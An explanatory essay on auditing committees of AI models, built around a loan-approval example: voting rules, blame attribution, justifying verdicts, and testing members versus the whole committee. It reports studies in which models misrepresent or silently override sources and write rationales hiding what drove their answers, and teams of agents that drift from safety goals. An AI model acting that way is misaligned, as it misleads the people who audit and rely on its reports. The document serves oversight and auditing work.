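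Suppose M1 had missed the debt too. All three members would then accept the debt condition, and correcting any one of them would leave a 2 to 1 majority for the same mistake. There would be no decisive error by the benchmark's definition, even though every member made the same error and it led to a bad loan. Chockler and Halpern's measure handles this better, giving each of the three votes a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

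Members that share many of their errors will often produce such cases. The earlier estimates assumed that each member judges each condition correctly 90% of the time. Under that assumption, if the members err independently, all three have missed the debt in only about 4% of the loans that the committee wrongly approves for applicants whose only problem is a hidden debt. If the members have a 39% chance of sharing one judgment on each condition, the figure is about 71%. For a committee of similar models, a search for the decisive error could therefore fail in most of the cases where an auditor would want to use it.

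Even when a log contains a decisive step, experts may not agree on which it is. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs, and they differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another considers either order acceptable. The loan example shows that even when everyone agrees on the facts, the rule and each member's errors, there can still be two culprits.

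Some newer methods don't require a single culprit. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs a model to list every agent it has good evidence against, or to return an empty list. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents that worked on a task vote on what went wrong, and each can accuse several components or none. When the agents assessed the case separately, this worked better than a single outside model in all nine comparisons. When they read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same component, often wrongly. So a committee's members can help find its errors, but their agreement is weak evidence if they have already discussed the case.

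### When no member made an error

The rule can also be at fault. Suppose the lender gives each member a different set of documents and asks whether those documents show an undisclosed debt. M1's documents include a credit report that shows one. M2 has the applicant's bank statements and M3 has the tax returns, and neither shows any debt. All three answer correctly. The software counts two votes to one that there is no undisclosed debt, and the committee approves the loan.

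The error lies in the rule, which gives two files with no record of the debt more weight than one file that shows it. No member's answer was mistaken. M2's and M3's answers are but-for causes of the approval, but changing the verdict through them would require one of them to misreport its documents. A veto on this question would have prevented the loan.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. It concludes that we can attribute such harm only to the agents as a group. This may be right for agents that interact freely, but it would be too pessimistic here, because the lender can fix the problem by changing one line of the software. An auditor who examines only the members will miss this, so it helps that Chaughule and colleagues treated the override as a component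 with its own share of the credit.

A method for tracing errors should be able to find that nobody was at fault, even if it already counts the rule as a possible cause. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a test built from the patterns of 42 real robot accidents, including 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was to blame. Du and Chen told model judges that they could answer "NONE", but the judges still named a culprit every time, in all three formats of the test. The study mainly used Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, so current models might do better. Still, a model judge's accusation is weak evidence until someone has shown that the same judge can also find nobody at fault.

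Their own system, Audita, assigned no blame in these accidents. It keeps a signed record of every message between the agents, works out which messages caused the harm, and reruns the case without each suspected cause to check that the harm disappears. It then checks separately whether the agent broke a rule that applied to it. Where two commands would each have been enough to cause an accident, it gives each a degree of 1/2 instead of choosing between them. Audita's perfect score on the simulated accidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answers come from the same theory of causation that it uses. The judges' failures are more informative, since a method that must name one culprit can't be right about an accident with two or none.

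Du and Chen also tested a system in which three models solve a mathematics problem and a fourth, the aggregator, combines their answers. They planted some of the errors. In 95% to 98% of the failures, the model that made the mistake and the aggregator were both causes. The aggregator counted as a cause because it had a stated duty to combine the answers correctly, and doing so would have prevented the failure. A label that names only the model with the wrong answer would omit the aggregator's role.

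But the result depends on that duty. In the loan example, the software did what its developer specified. If the developer had also required it to alert a human whenever all members refused a loan, and it hadn't done so, we would count that omission among the causes and call it a fault. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the duties, the verdict on who was at fault changed in about 70% of cases. An auditor can establish what caused a bad loan from the votes and the rule, but needs to know what each part of the committee was supposed to do before calling any of it an error.

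## Explaining a verdict through a member's reasons

An applicant who asks why the lender refused a loan can get two kinds of answer. The lender might say that three models judged the application and the software counted their votes, which describes what produced the refusal. Or it might cite an undisclosed debt, a reason that justifies the refusal if the debt exists.

When one loan officer decides, the same fact often both causes and justifies the decision, as when the officer finds a debt and refuses the loan because of it. But if a lender tosses a coin and happens to refuse someone who is hiding a debt, the debt justifies the refusal without having caused it. Something similar happened in the money-laundering system, where the judge wrote legal justifications for flags that mostly came from the wallet override. An auditor who explains a committee's verdict by quoting a member therefore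 has to check that the member's reasons both helped to produce the verdict and support it.

### Agreement on the verdict but not on the reasons

Under the conclusion-based rule, the loan committee refuses the application unanimously, but M1 refuses because of a debt, M2 because the income is too low, and M3 because it doubts the applicant's identity. Each member rejects the reasons the other two give.

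Suppose the lender's letter gives M1's reason, and the applicant proves that the debt belongs to someone else. M1 now approves, but M2 and M3 still refuse, so the applicant gets a second refusal on a ground the first letter did not mention. To get the loan, the applicant has to answer any two of the three objections. No single member's report contains this information, because it depends on the rule and all three reports together.

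Moen's *Collectivizing Public Reason* gives a similar example in which three Belgian regions all support a common currency. One region wants lower transaction costs, another wants better control of inflation and the third wants lower interest rates, and each rejects the other two reasons. Belgium then has a unanimous decision, but a majority doesn't accept any of the reasons for it. Some political philosophers think it is enough that each region has a sufficient reason of its own. Moen thinks groups decide better if they have to find a shared reason, because members then have to exchange information and examine their own views.

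Models seem to agree on answers much more often than on reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical questions and found that, on average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the medical concepts that either of them cited. Their reasons may still be compatible, since two doctors can cite different symptoms of the same disease. But *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes some systems that merged their agents' conclusions even though the agents had located the same disease in mutually exclusive parts of the body, or given it mutually exclusive causes.

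Divergent reasons may also be a sign that the verdict is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) argues that rationales should cite the same mechanism when answers agree because they rest on knowledge, but will differ when the answers share an error, because there is no real mechanism to cite. By this standard, the lender should review the loan committee's unanimous refusal.

### Reasons that belong to no member

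Under the premise-based rule, the committee does have stated reasons for approving the loan, namely that the applicant meets each of the three conditions. But each member accepts only two of these reasons, so none holds all three. M1's report is an argument for refusing the loan, so quoting it would not explain the approval.

An auditor might instead combine parts of different members' reports, such as M1's on identity and M2's on the debt condition, but the parts may contradict each other. Suppose M1 confirmed the applicant's identity because a credit report matched the applicant's history, and found a hidden debt in the same credit report. M2 checked the identity against a passport and found no debt, because it decided that the credit report belonged to someone else with the same name. The combined explanation would use the credit report to confirm the applicant's identity, but treat it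 as someone else's when explaining the lack of debt. The rule can't detect this contradiction, because the agenda doesn't include the question of whose credit report it is.

*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) offers a way to state such reasons accurately. Its logic distinguishes one majority that supports two premises from two different majorities that each support one. In the loan example, two members accept the identity condition and two accept the income condition, but only M1 accepts both. The lender can truthfully report that a majority accepted each condition, but not that a majority accepted any two together.

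An applicant can learn what to change from the committee's reasons, even if no member holds all of them. Suppose the committee refuses a loan because most members reject the debt condition, while most accept the other two. If the applicant convinces a majority that there is no hidden debt, the committee will approve the loan. Moen reports that Pettit counts this openness in favour of the premise-based rule, since people can challenge a decision by questioning the reasons for it.

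A lender could also remove the conflict by changing its policy. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Justifiable group choice*, show that votes on the criteria can justify a majority decision if the policy leaves a gap between the necessary and the sufficient conditions for it. If the three conditions are necessary for a loan but not sufficient, the lender may refuse someone who meets them all. Majority voting on all four propositions is then always consistent, because any majority that approves a loan also accepts every condition. In the loan example, the committee could accept all three conditions and still refuse the loan, but the applicant would again be refused without a stated ground.

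### Courts without a majority opinion

Courts have long had to explain decisions that their members reached for different reasons. On the US Supreme Court, the nine Justices vote on the outcome, and a member of the majority writes the justification. Moen points out that the writer may be the only one who accepts that justification. If no rationale has the support of five Justices, as in the *Tidewater* case, lower courts have to work out what the decision means for later cases.

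The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard instruction in *Marks v. United States* (1977). When no rationale has the support of five Justices, the Court's holding is the position of those who agreed with the outcome on the "narrowest grounds". *Marks* was about people convicted of transporting obscene material, and it depended on an earlier decision, *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966). In *Memoirs*, three Justices held that the Constitution protects such material unless it is "utterly without redeeming social value". Two others agreed with the outcome because they thought the government could never suppress obscenity.

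An appeals court had concluded that a standard supported by only three Justices never became law, but the Supreme Court treated it as the holding. This makes sense because the two Justices who would protect everything would also protect whatever the other three would, so all five agree wherever the three would grant protection.

The instruction is much harder to apply when the positions are not nested. LexPlug's *United States v. Robison* summarises a dissent in which Judge Wilson, of a federal appeals court, argued that *Marks* works only if one opinion is a logical subset of another. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), a case about which wetlands federal law protects, four Justices proposed one test and Justice Kennedy another, and neither test included the other.

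The loan committee has the same problem under the conclusion-based rule. Its three grounds for refusal are a hidden debt, a low income and a false identity. None of these implies another, so none is the narrowest.

Even when courts can identify a narrowest ground, it may have almost no support. Wermiel, in *SCOTUS for law students*, describes *Freeman v. United States* (2011), which concerned whether defendants who had made a plea deal could benefit when the sentencing guidelines later became more lenient. Four Justices thought they generally could, four thought they never could, and Justice Sotomayor thought it depended on the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can’t Agree?* asks whether lower courts can be bound by an opinion like hers that every other Justice disagrees with.

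Williams, in *Questioning marks*, distinguishes three ways lower courts have answered such questions: looking for an implicit consensus, following the Justice who cast the fifth vote, and counting votes issue by issue. The issue-by-issue approach resembles the premise-based rule, so it can produce a combination of views that no Justice holds.

The Court considered the problem again in *Hughes v. United States* (2018). Justice Breyer admitted that if he were asked to write something better than *Marks*, he wouldn't "know what to say". The Court decided the case without settling how to apply *Marks*, and the Justices still disagreed about it in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020).

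For a committee of models, the narrowest ground can also mislead when the positions are nested. Suppose M1 refuses anyone who earns less than 20,000 euros, M2 anyone below 25,000 and M3 anyone below 30,000. All three refuse an applicant who earns 18,000. The narrowest ground is M1's, and all three members accept that an income below 20,000 is reason to refuse. But if the applicant takes 20,000 as the committee's standard and reapplies with an income of 22,000, M2 and M3 will outvote M1. M2's threshold of 25,000 predicts the committee's verdicts.

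### The cost of explaining an ensemble

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied whether combining models makes their decisions harder to explain. They compared single models with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models by majority or weighted vote. They counted a model as interpretable if a computer can find explanations of its decisions efficiently.

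One kind of explanation they study is a sufficient reason. This is a set of inputs that guarantees the model's output as long as they keep their actual values, whatever happens to the other inputs. In symbols, a set S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z,

where the inputs in S keep their values from x and all the others take their values from z. If a lender refuses everyone with an undisclosed debt, for instance, the debt alone is a sufficient reason for a refusal.

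The table shows how hard three tasks are for decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input, and for linear models, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Computers can usually do polynomial-time tasks efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient general method exists for NP-complete and coNP-complete tasks, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete tasks are harder still.

| Task | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
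|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change that could reverse the output | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

This difficulty remains even when the individual models are made smaller. Two linear models are enough to make the first two tasks in the table intractable, and five are enough to make the third Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The proof for two models uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Suppose one model outputs yes if a sum is at least 100 and the other outputs yes if it is at most 100. Both output yes only if the sum is exactly 100, and it can be very hard to find out whether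 any combination of inputs achieves this.

A few decision trees are easier to handle. If each of k trees has at most m endpoints, a program can do most of these tasks by checking roughly mᵏ combinations of endpoints. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have a million combinations, but ten such trees have 10²⁰. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard even for a single tree, though with few trees a program can efficiently find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary inputs.

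These results don't show that a committee of language models is harder to explain than one language model. Language models are neural networks, and Bassan and colleagues found no such gap for neural networks, because a program can efficiently rewrite an ensemble of networks as one larger network. Explaining a single network is already intractable in this sense, so adding two more and a vote doesn't put the task in a harder class.

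It is hard to explain how each model on the loan committee gets from an application to its votes. The step from the votes to the verdict is easy to explain, since the models cast only nine votes on the conditions and anyone can check all 512 combinations.

### Deriving the verdict from the votes

If the lender has recorded the votes, an auditor can explain the approval under the premise-based rule as follows.

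1. M1 and M2 accepted the identity condition, M1 and M3 the income condition, and M2 and M3 the debt condition. Two votes out of three are enough, so the committee accepted all three.
2. The lending policy grants a loan to anyone who meets all three conditions, so the committee approved the loan.
3. All three members voted against the loan itself, but the rule does not count those votes.

If we treat the votes as inputs, the six votes in favour of the conditions form a sufficient reason for the approval. The last step isn't needed to derive the verdict, but without it most readers would assume that at least one member favoured the loan.

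This explains how the votes produced the approval. It doesn't explain why M1 accepted the applicant's identity or show that the lender should have used this rule. Someone who thinks a committee should never overrule all its members could accept every step and still object to the result.

### Justifying a verdict from principles

The lender needs a justification to answer such an objection. In *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, Boixel and Endriss (2020) define a justification as a set of normative principles together with an explanation of how they require the outcome. The explanation must contain no unnecessary steps, and at least one voting rule must satisfy all the principles.

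In one example, two voters rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and a third voter ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. To justify choosing *a*, we can begin with one of the two voters who agree. Voting alone, that voter would choose *a*. The other two voters have opposite rankings, so they cancel out and leave all three options tied. If two groups have a winner in common, they should still choose it when they vote together. The single voter and the tied pair have only *a* in common, so *a* wins. People can accept each of these principles without knowing which voting rule the group used.

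Boixel and Endriss also wrote a program that finds such justifications. With three voters and three options, it took 5 to 30 minutes to find all of them for a given outcome. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) presents a method fast enough for decisions of practical interest. *Structured Justifications for Binary Aggregation* (De Jong, 2025) extends the approach to yes-or-no questions with logical constraints, like those the loan committee decides.

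The same votes can justify opposite verdicts on the loan, depending on which principles the lender accepts. The committee has to approve if the lender accepts the principle that a majority should decide each condition and that the verdict should follow from the policy, but it has to refuse if the lender accepts the principle that the committee should never contradict a unanimous judgment. Boixel and Endriss proved that the same set of principles cannot justify two outcomes for the same votes. The loan example shows that no rule consistent with the policy can satisfy both principles in every case, so the lender has to choose between them.

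An auditor should also check that the committee's rule satisfies the principles used to justify its verdict. Boixel and Endriss allow a group to defend an outcome with any principles its audience accepts, whether or not the group's rule satisfies them. A lender with a premise-based committee could therefore defend a refusal that every member supported by appealing to respect for unanimity. That defence would fit the case, but the lender's rule would violate the principle whenever the votes fell as they do in the loan example.

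### When a synthesiser's rationale explains its verdict

A synthesiser follows no fixed rule, so its verdict can't be derived from the votes, but it usually writes a rationale. Suppose it approves the loan and explains that M1's report of a debt is mistaken, because the credit report belongs to someone else with the same name. An auditor can read M1's output to check what it reported, but it is much harder to check whether the mix-up over names is what led the synthesiser to approve.

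The developer's instructions to the synthesiser affect whether its reasons come from the members. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) used a prompt, adapted from an earlier system called Mixture-of-Agents, that tells the synthesiser not to simply replicate the members' answers and allows it to reach a better one. Such a synthesiser may give a reason that no member gave. The synthesiser in *The Confident Liar* (2026) is instead told not to add arguments or evidence missing from the debate it reads, which makes its rationale easier to check if it follows the instruction.

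A synthesiser may not represent a member's reasons faithfully. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models faithfully represent sources they tend to oppose. In 65% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then misrepresented it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to override the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81% of cases. These are not the newest models, but a synthesiser that behaved the same way could leave out M1's warning about the debt and still write a rationale that looks responsible.

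A rationale explains the synthesiser's verdict only if it describes what led to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it gives a correct causal account, at some level of abstraction, of the computation behind the output. Models' explanations are often unfaithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

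The evidence on when to trust a rationale is mixed. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, but a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A synthesiser that reads three clear refusals may not need to reason in writing. *TriEx* (2026), however, found that agents' explanations of their moves in games became less faithful as the situation became more complex. The findings are compatible because *TriEx* checked whether explanations fitted the situation and the move, not whether the model needed to write them to choose the move.

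Asking the members about their part in the decision may not help either. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired copies of Llama-3.3-70B in a game with shared gains and losses, and asked the agents to divide the credit or blame after each round. They found no significant link between how much an agent favoured itself in that division and how much weight it gave its partner when choosing, after controlling for how far apart the partners' choices were.

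A better test is to change what the rationale presents as decisive and see whether the verdict changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a test of this kind. An auditor could alter the application so that the credit report clearly belongs to the applicant, have the members judge it again and run the synthesiser many times on their new reports. If the synthesiser approved the loan in 80 of 100 runs before the change and in 78 afterwards, the mix-up over names probably made little difference to the verdict.

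The auditor should also change details the rationale doesn't mention, such as the order of the reports or the names of the models that wrote them. The medical audit found that some systems gave more weight to an opinion because it came from an agent labelled "Radiologist". If the label changes the verdict but the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale is at best an incomplete explanation.

Developers can train models to do better on such tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvements on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others. An auditor should therefore use a test that the developer didn't train on.

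A rationale that fails these tests can still contain a good reason for the verdict. If the credit report belongs to someone else, M1 was wrong about the debt, regardless of why the synthesiser approved the loan. The lender can check this by comparing the date of birth on the credit report with the applicant's.

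## What testing the members shows about the committee

Checking a date of birth can settle one disputed application, but a committee that decides thousands of them needs a broader check. One obvious option is a member audit, in which the lender gives each model old applications with known outcomes and marks its answers. Even if M1, M2 and M3 each take this test separately and none of them approves a bad loan, the committee could still approve one.

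### Perfect members and a bad loan

This conclusion can be wrong even if the members answer in the committee exactly as they did in the test. In the earlier example of an applicant whose only problem is a hidden debt, M1 refuses the loan because of the debt, while M2 and M3 miss it and refuse for mistaken reasons. All three refusals are correct, so all three models pass the test, but the premise-based rule approves the loan. On a test containing only such applicants, every member would score 100% and the committee would score 0%.

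Of the committee's 8³ = 512 possible profiles, 64 lead to approval. A majority can accept a condition in four ways, because either all three members accept it or exactly one of them rejects it. With three conditions, this makes 4³ = 64 profiles.

| Members that reject at least one condition | Profiles that lead to approval | Members in favour of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| One | 21 | 2 |
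| Two | 36 | 1 |
| Three | 6 | 0 |

In 42 of the 64 approvals, most members reject the loan, including six in which all three do. The committee never rejects a loan that most members favour, because two members who favour it both accept every condition, which gives every condition a majority. An auditor who knows only the members' votes on the loan can therefore infer the committee's decision when most members favour the loan, but not when most reject it.

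These numbers count the possible profiles, not how often each one occurs. The 512 profiles would be equally likely only if the members tossed a coin on each condition, and competent members agree far more often than that. With 90% accuracy and the correlated errors assumed earlier, the six extreme profiles occur for about 1 in 1,400 applicants who meet all the conditions. Even a test of the whole committee on 1,000 such applicants would have about an even chance of producing none of them.

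The lender's test failed because it covered only the members' answers about the loan. If the lender had also marked their answers on identity, income and debt, M2 and M3 would each have got two of those three wrong.

### What error rates leave open

Suppose the lender improves the test and finds that each of the three members misjudges the debt condition in 10 of 100 applications. The committee's error rate depends on how these errors overlap. If the 30 errors fall on 30 different applications, the majority is right every time. If all three members are wrong on the same ten applications, the committee gets those ten wrong. If exactly two members are wrong on each misjudged application, the committee gets 15 wrong, which is more than any of its members.

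An auditor can remove this uncertainty by giving all members the same applications and recording each member's answer to each one. Software can then apply the committee's rule to the recorded answers.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much overlapping errors matter when a committee votes on a single question. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a program is correct. They used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and how strongly each pair's errors were correlated. They then predicted how committees of three to nine voters would do on the other half under every possible voting threshold. The error rates alone predicted the committees' losses with an R² of 0.840, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Adding the correlations raised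 the R² to 0.967.

Li and Hai also used the members' error rates to choose a better voting threshold than a simple majority for each committee, given how bad wrong approvals are relative to wrong refusals. The error rates produced about four fifths of the total improvement, and the correlations produced the rest. For a committee that only votes, and only on one question, auditing the members therefore gives the auditor much of what they need.

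Testing the members is even more informative if they are copies of one model. In Li and Hai's data, repeated runs of the same model made almost the same errors, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than one run. Testing one copy is then nearly as good as testing the committee, except on linked questions, where majority votes among the copies can give the committee contradictory answers.

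*SLMJury* found something similar for panels of different models. All ten of its three-judge panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best judge alone scored 89.55%.

Making a committee larger doesn't necessarily correct its members' errors. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that a majority of enough independent votes will almost certainly pick the right answer if each voter is even slightly more likely to choose it than any other. But the theorem applies only when there are more than K/Δ² voters, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is how much more likely each voter is to choose the right answer than the next most likely one. With two possible answers and voters who are each right 60% of the time, the committee needs more than 50 members.

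Correlated errors weaken the result further, because they put a limit on what extra voters can achieve. Li and Hai derive the error rate of an infinitely large committee of similar members as

ε = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that produce their votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open models from different families they found an average ρ of about 0.6. Members that are right 80% of the time would then still be wrong about 14% of the time as a committee, however many of them voted.

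### When members influence one another

Everything so far assumes that members answer in the committee as they do alone. If they read one another's outputs before answering, a test of isolated models may measure judgments that the committee never uses. This problem can arise under any aggregation rule. In *SLMJury*, for instance, judges that debated instead of voting scored 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points lower than their strongest member did alone.

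Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used a naming game to study the effect of interaction. In each round, two randomly picked agents each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a group. The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words, with all the agents in a group running on the same model. They simulated 1,000 games among 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair.

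Playing the game changed the agents' preferences in three ways. In some groups, it amplified a preference the agents already had. In others, agents with no initial preference came to favour one word. Some groups even settled on the word their agents had initially disfavoured. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups of different models could also settle on different words when their agents' initial preferences were similar. All four models had almost the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

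The bias grew with the size of the group until, in most cases, the same word won every game. This took only two agents with one pair of words and about 10,000 with another. An auditor who tested a small version of a system could therefore miss a bias that appears in the full one.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had already traced such a bias to the agents themselves, who showed it only when they had certain memories. In one of their examples, agents choosing between the letters M and Q showed no significant preference in the first two rounds. In the third round, they chose M 84.8% of the time after a particular pair of failed matches, but chose Q only 45.1% of the time after the same two rounds with the letters swapped.

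This suggests a better audit, which tests members with each memory they could have. An agent that remembers up to five rounds can have 1,365 different memories, and Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word given every one of them. Simulations based on these measurements closely matched games played by the models themselves. The group's bias therefore followed from its members' dispositions, but testing agents with empty memories couldn't reveal it. This audit would be harder to run on members that exchange free text, because they can encounter far more than 1,365 contexts.

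A committee that votes resembles these games only loosely. Its members aren't rewarded for agreeing, its questions usually have right answers, and a rule combines the votes at the end. M1, M2 and M3 never see one another's answers, so they couldn't develop a bias this way. The experiments are more relevant to a standing panel that rereads its own past verdicts.

### Committees that debate before voting

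*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses a setup closer to how a committee might work. Copies of a model first answered independently, then saw one another's answers and revised their own over seven rounds. In one task, ten agents chose shares to invest in. In another, six agents compared two answers, one of them from their own model, and judged which was better.

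At temperatures below about 0.5, a modest initial leaning became a group consensus within one or two rounds. The investors concentrated on American shares, the GPT-3.5 judges favoured GPT-3.5's answers, and both groups' decisions got worse. Higher temperatures reduced the effect. This makes auditing harder because developers often lower the temperature to make votes repeatable, which can also make a debate more biased.

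Okawa explains the result with a model from physics. In a simplified form for two options and a large group, it is

m(t + 1) = tanh[(c · m(t) + b) / T],

where m(t) is the share of agents choosing one option in round t minus the share choosing the other, b is each agent's own leaning, c is how strongly the other agents' answers pull on it, and T is the temperature. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

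Suppose T is 1 and b is 0.05. Alone, the members split 52.5% to 47.5%, and an auditor would need well over a thousand runs to distinguish this from a coin toss. Discussion moves the split only to 55–45 if c is 0.5, but to 98–2 by the seventh round if c is 2. The turning point is c/T = 1. An audit of isolated members measures b, but c matters more here, and an auditor can measure it only by showing a member the others' answers.

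Okawa had three copies of each model debate, and estimated each model's leaning and its susceptibility to the others from how the copies' answers changed. These estimates closely predicted what happened when GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek debated together. The mixed groups also reached a weaker biased consensus than the groups of copies. So testing members can help an auditor predict a debate, if the test includes some debating.

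In other experiments, the group's answer was harder to predict. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) had six models rate 90 moral statements from 1 to 7, first alone and then after four rounds of discussion. The committee had an explicit rule, which was to average the final ratings. Comparing that average with the average of the same models' solo ratings isolates the effect of discussion, especially since the solo prompts also described the model as part of a group. For most models and for the mixed group, the solo ratings did not reliably predict the group's, which tended to be more extreme. Adding a supervisor model to guide the others towards agreement did not reliably lead them to adopt the supervisor's way of reasoning.

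The direction of the change can matter for safety. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that all six models tested judged harming one person to benefit others more acceptable after a discussion in groups of two or three than they did alone.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so the effects may differ in size in current models. But the basic problem for a member audit doesn't depend on the models' ability. If members discuss a loan before they vote, the auditor has to test the votes they cast after that discussion.

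### Teams that divide the work

In many systems, models divide a task among themselves instead of each judging all of it. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams met business goals better but behaved less in line with their safety training.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason. In one task, they asked for software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but the data made meeting both targets impossible. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

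With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. How a model behaved alone or in one team was not a good guide to how it would behave in another team.

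Much of the sepsis gap came from agents keeping to their own part of the job. Teams less often ran the complete program on real data, less often discovered that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the recommender gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and made one coder responsible for the whole system's safety.

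However, diffusion of responsibility isn't a safe assumption for every system. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) predicted that telling agents they shared responsibility for reporting problems would do more harm in longer chains of organisations. The experiment did not support this prediction for either model tested.

These teams don't vote, so their failures can't show how the loan committee would behave. They are a better comparison for a system like *HARP*'s, where separate agents examine policy, risk, fraud and compliance. Each agent could do its job properly while no agent checks for a problem that falls between two agents' jobs.

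### What a member audit can establish

A member audit still supports some firm conclusions about a committee that votes without discussion, but the rule determines which ones. Under the premise-based rule, the committee is competent on a condition if a majority of its members are. If M1 and M2 never miss a certain kind of hidden debt, the committee never accepts the debt condition for an applicant with such a debt, whatever M3 does, so the lending policy rules out approval. Competence in judging the loan as a whole doesn't carry over in the same way, even when all three members have it, as the perfect test scores showed.

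Under the veto rule, if M1 always detects such debts, that alone prevents the committee from approving a loan to anyone who has one. But M1's wrongful rejections also become the committee's. If M1 wrongly rejects every applicant with a foreign passport, so does the committee, and testing M2 and M3 wouldn't reveal this.

Adding a synthesiser with no fixed rule removes both guarantees. It could accept M3's answer over that of two members that have correctly found a debt. A member audit can then show that the synthesiser had good information, but not that it used it.

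Testing members separately is also the easiest way to discover that one of them is broken, contradicts itself or misreads a certain kind of document. If the developer replaces M2, the auditor can test the new M2 on the stored applications and calculate how the committee would have voted with it. If the members confer, the test should include runs in which each member sees a wrong answer from the others, to find out how easily it adopts that answer.

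### What a committee audit should test

An auditor can begin with the committee's rule alone, without running any model. In a few seconds, the auditor can feed all 512 profiles into the loan software and list the six in which it approves a loan that every member refuses. A test on real applications would probably miss these rare cases. With the list, the lender can decide in advance whether to accept such verdicts or send them to a human.

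The auditor should next run the complete system on realistic applications, especially borderline ones where the members are likely to split. If the members hold a discussion, the auditor should run each case several times and vary who speaks first, just as they would vary the order of the reports that a synthesiser reads. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) found that models in a dialogue are biased towards the position of the agent that starts it.

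The rule for combining the members' judgments deserves as much attention as the models. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of models look for faulty steps in other models' reasoning, and compared three ways of combining the same individual judgments: counting a step as faulty if any juror flagged it, doing so only if most did, or having a moderator lead the jurors to a consensus. Majority voting raised the fewest false alarms relative to its correct findings, but with mixed panels it caught only 38% to 63% of the errors. Testing the jurors again would not reveal that majority voting was discarding many of their correct findings.

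### What a committee should record

Tests before release can't cover every case, so an auditor will also have to investigate verdicts afterwards. The table lists what the system should record for those investigations.

| Record | What the auditor can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| Each member's judgment on every proposition, including the loan | Whether any member supported the verdict |
| Judgments before and after any discussion | Whether members changed one another's votes |
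| The rule in force, with its thresholds and tie-breaks | Which verdict the votes required |
| The order in which members spoke or the software read their votes | Whether the order affected the result |
| Model versions, settings and prompts | Whether the model under test is the one that voted |
| The synthesiser's full input and output | Whether it received a member's warning |
| Retries, unreadable answers and human overrides | Whether someone repeated the vote until the result changed |

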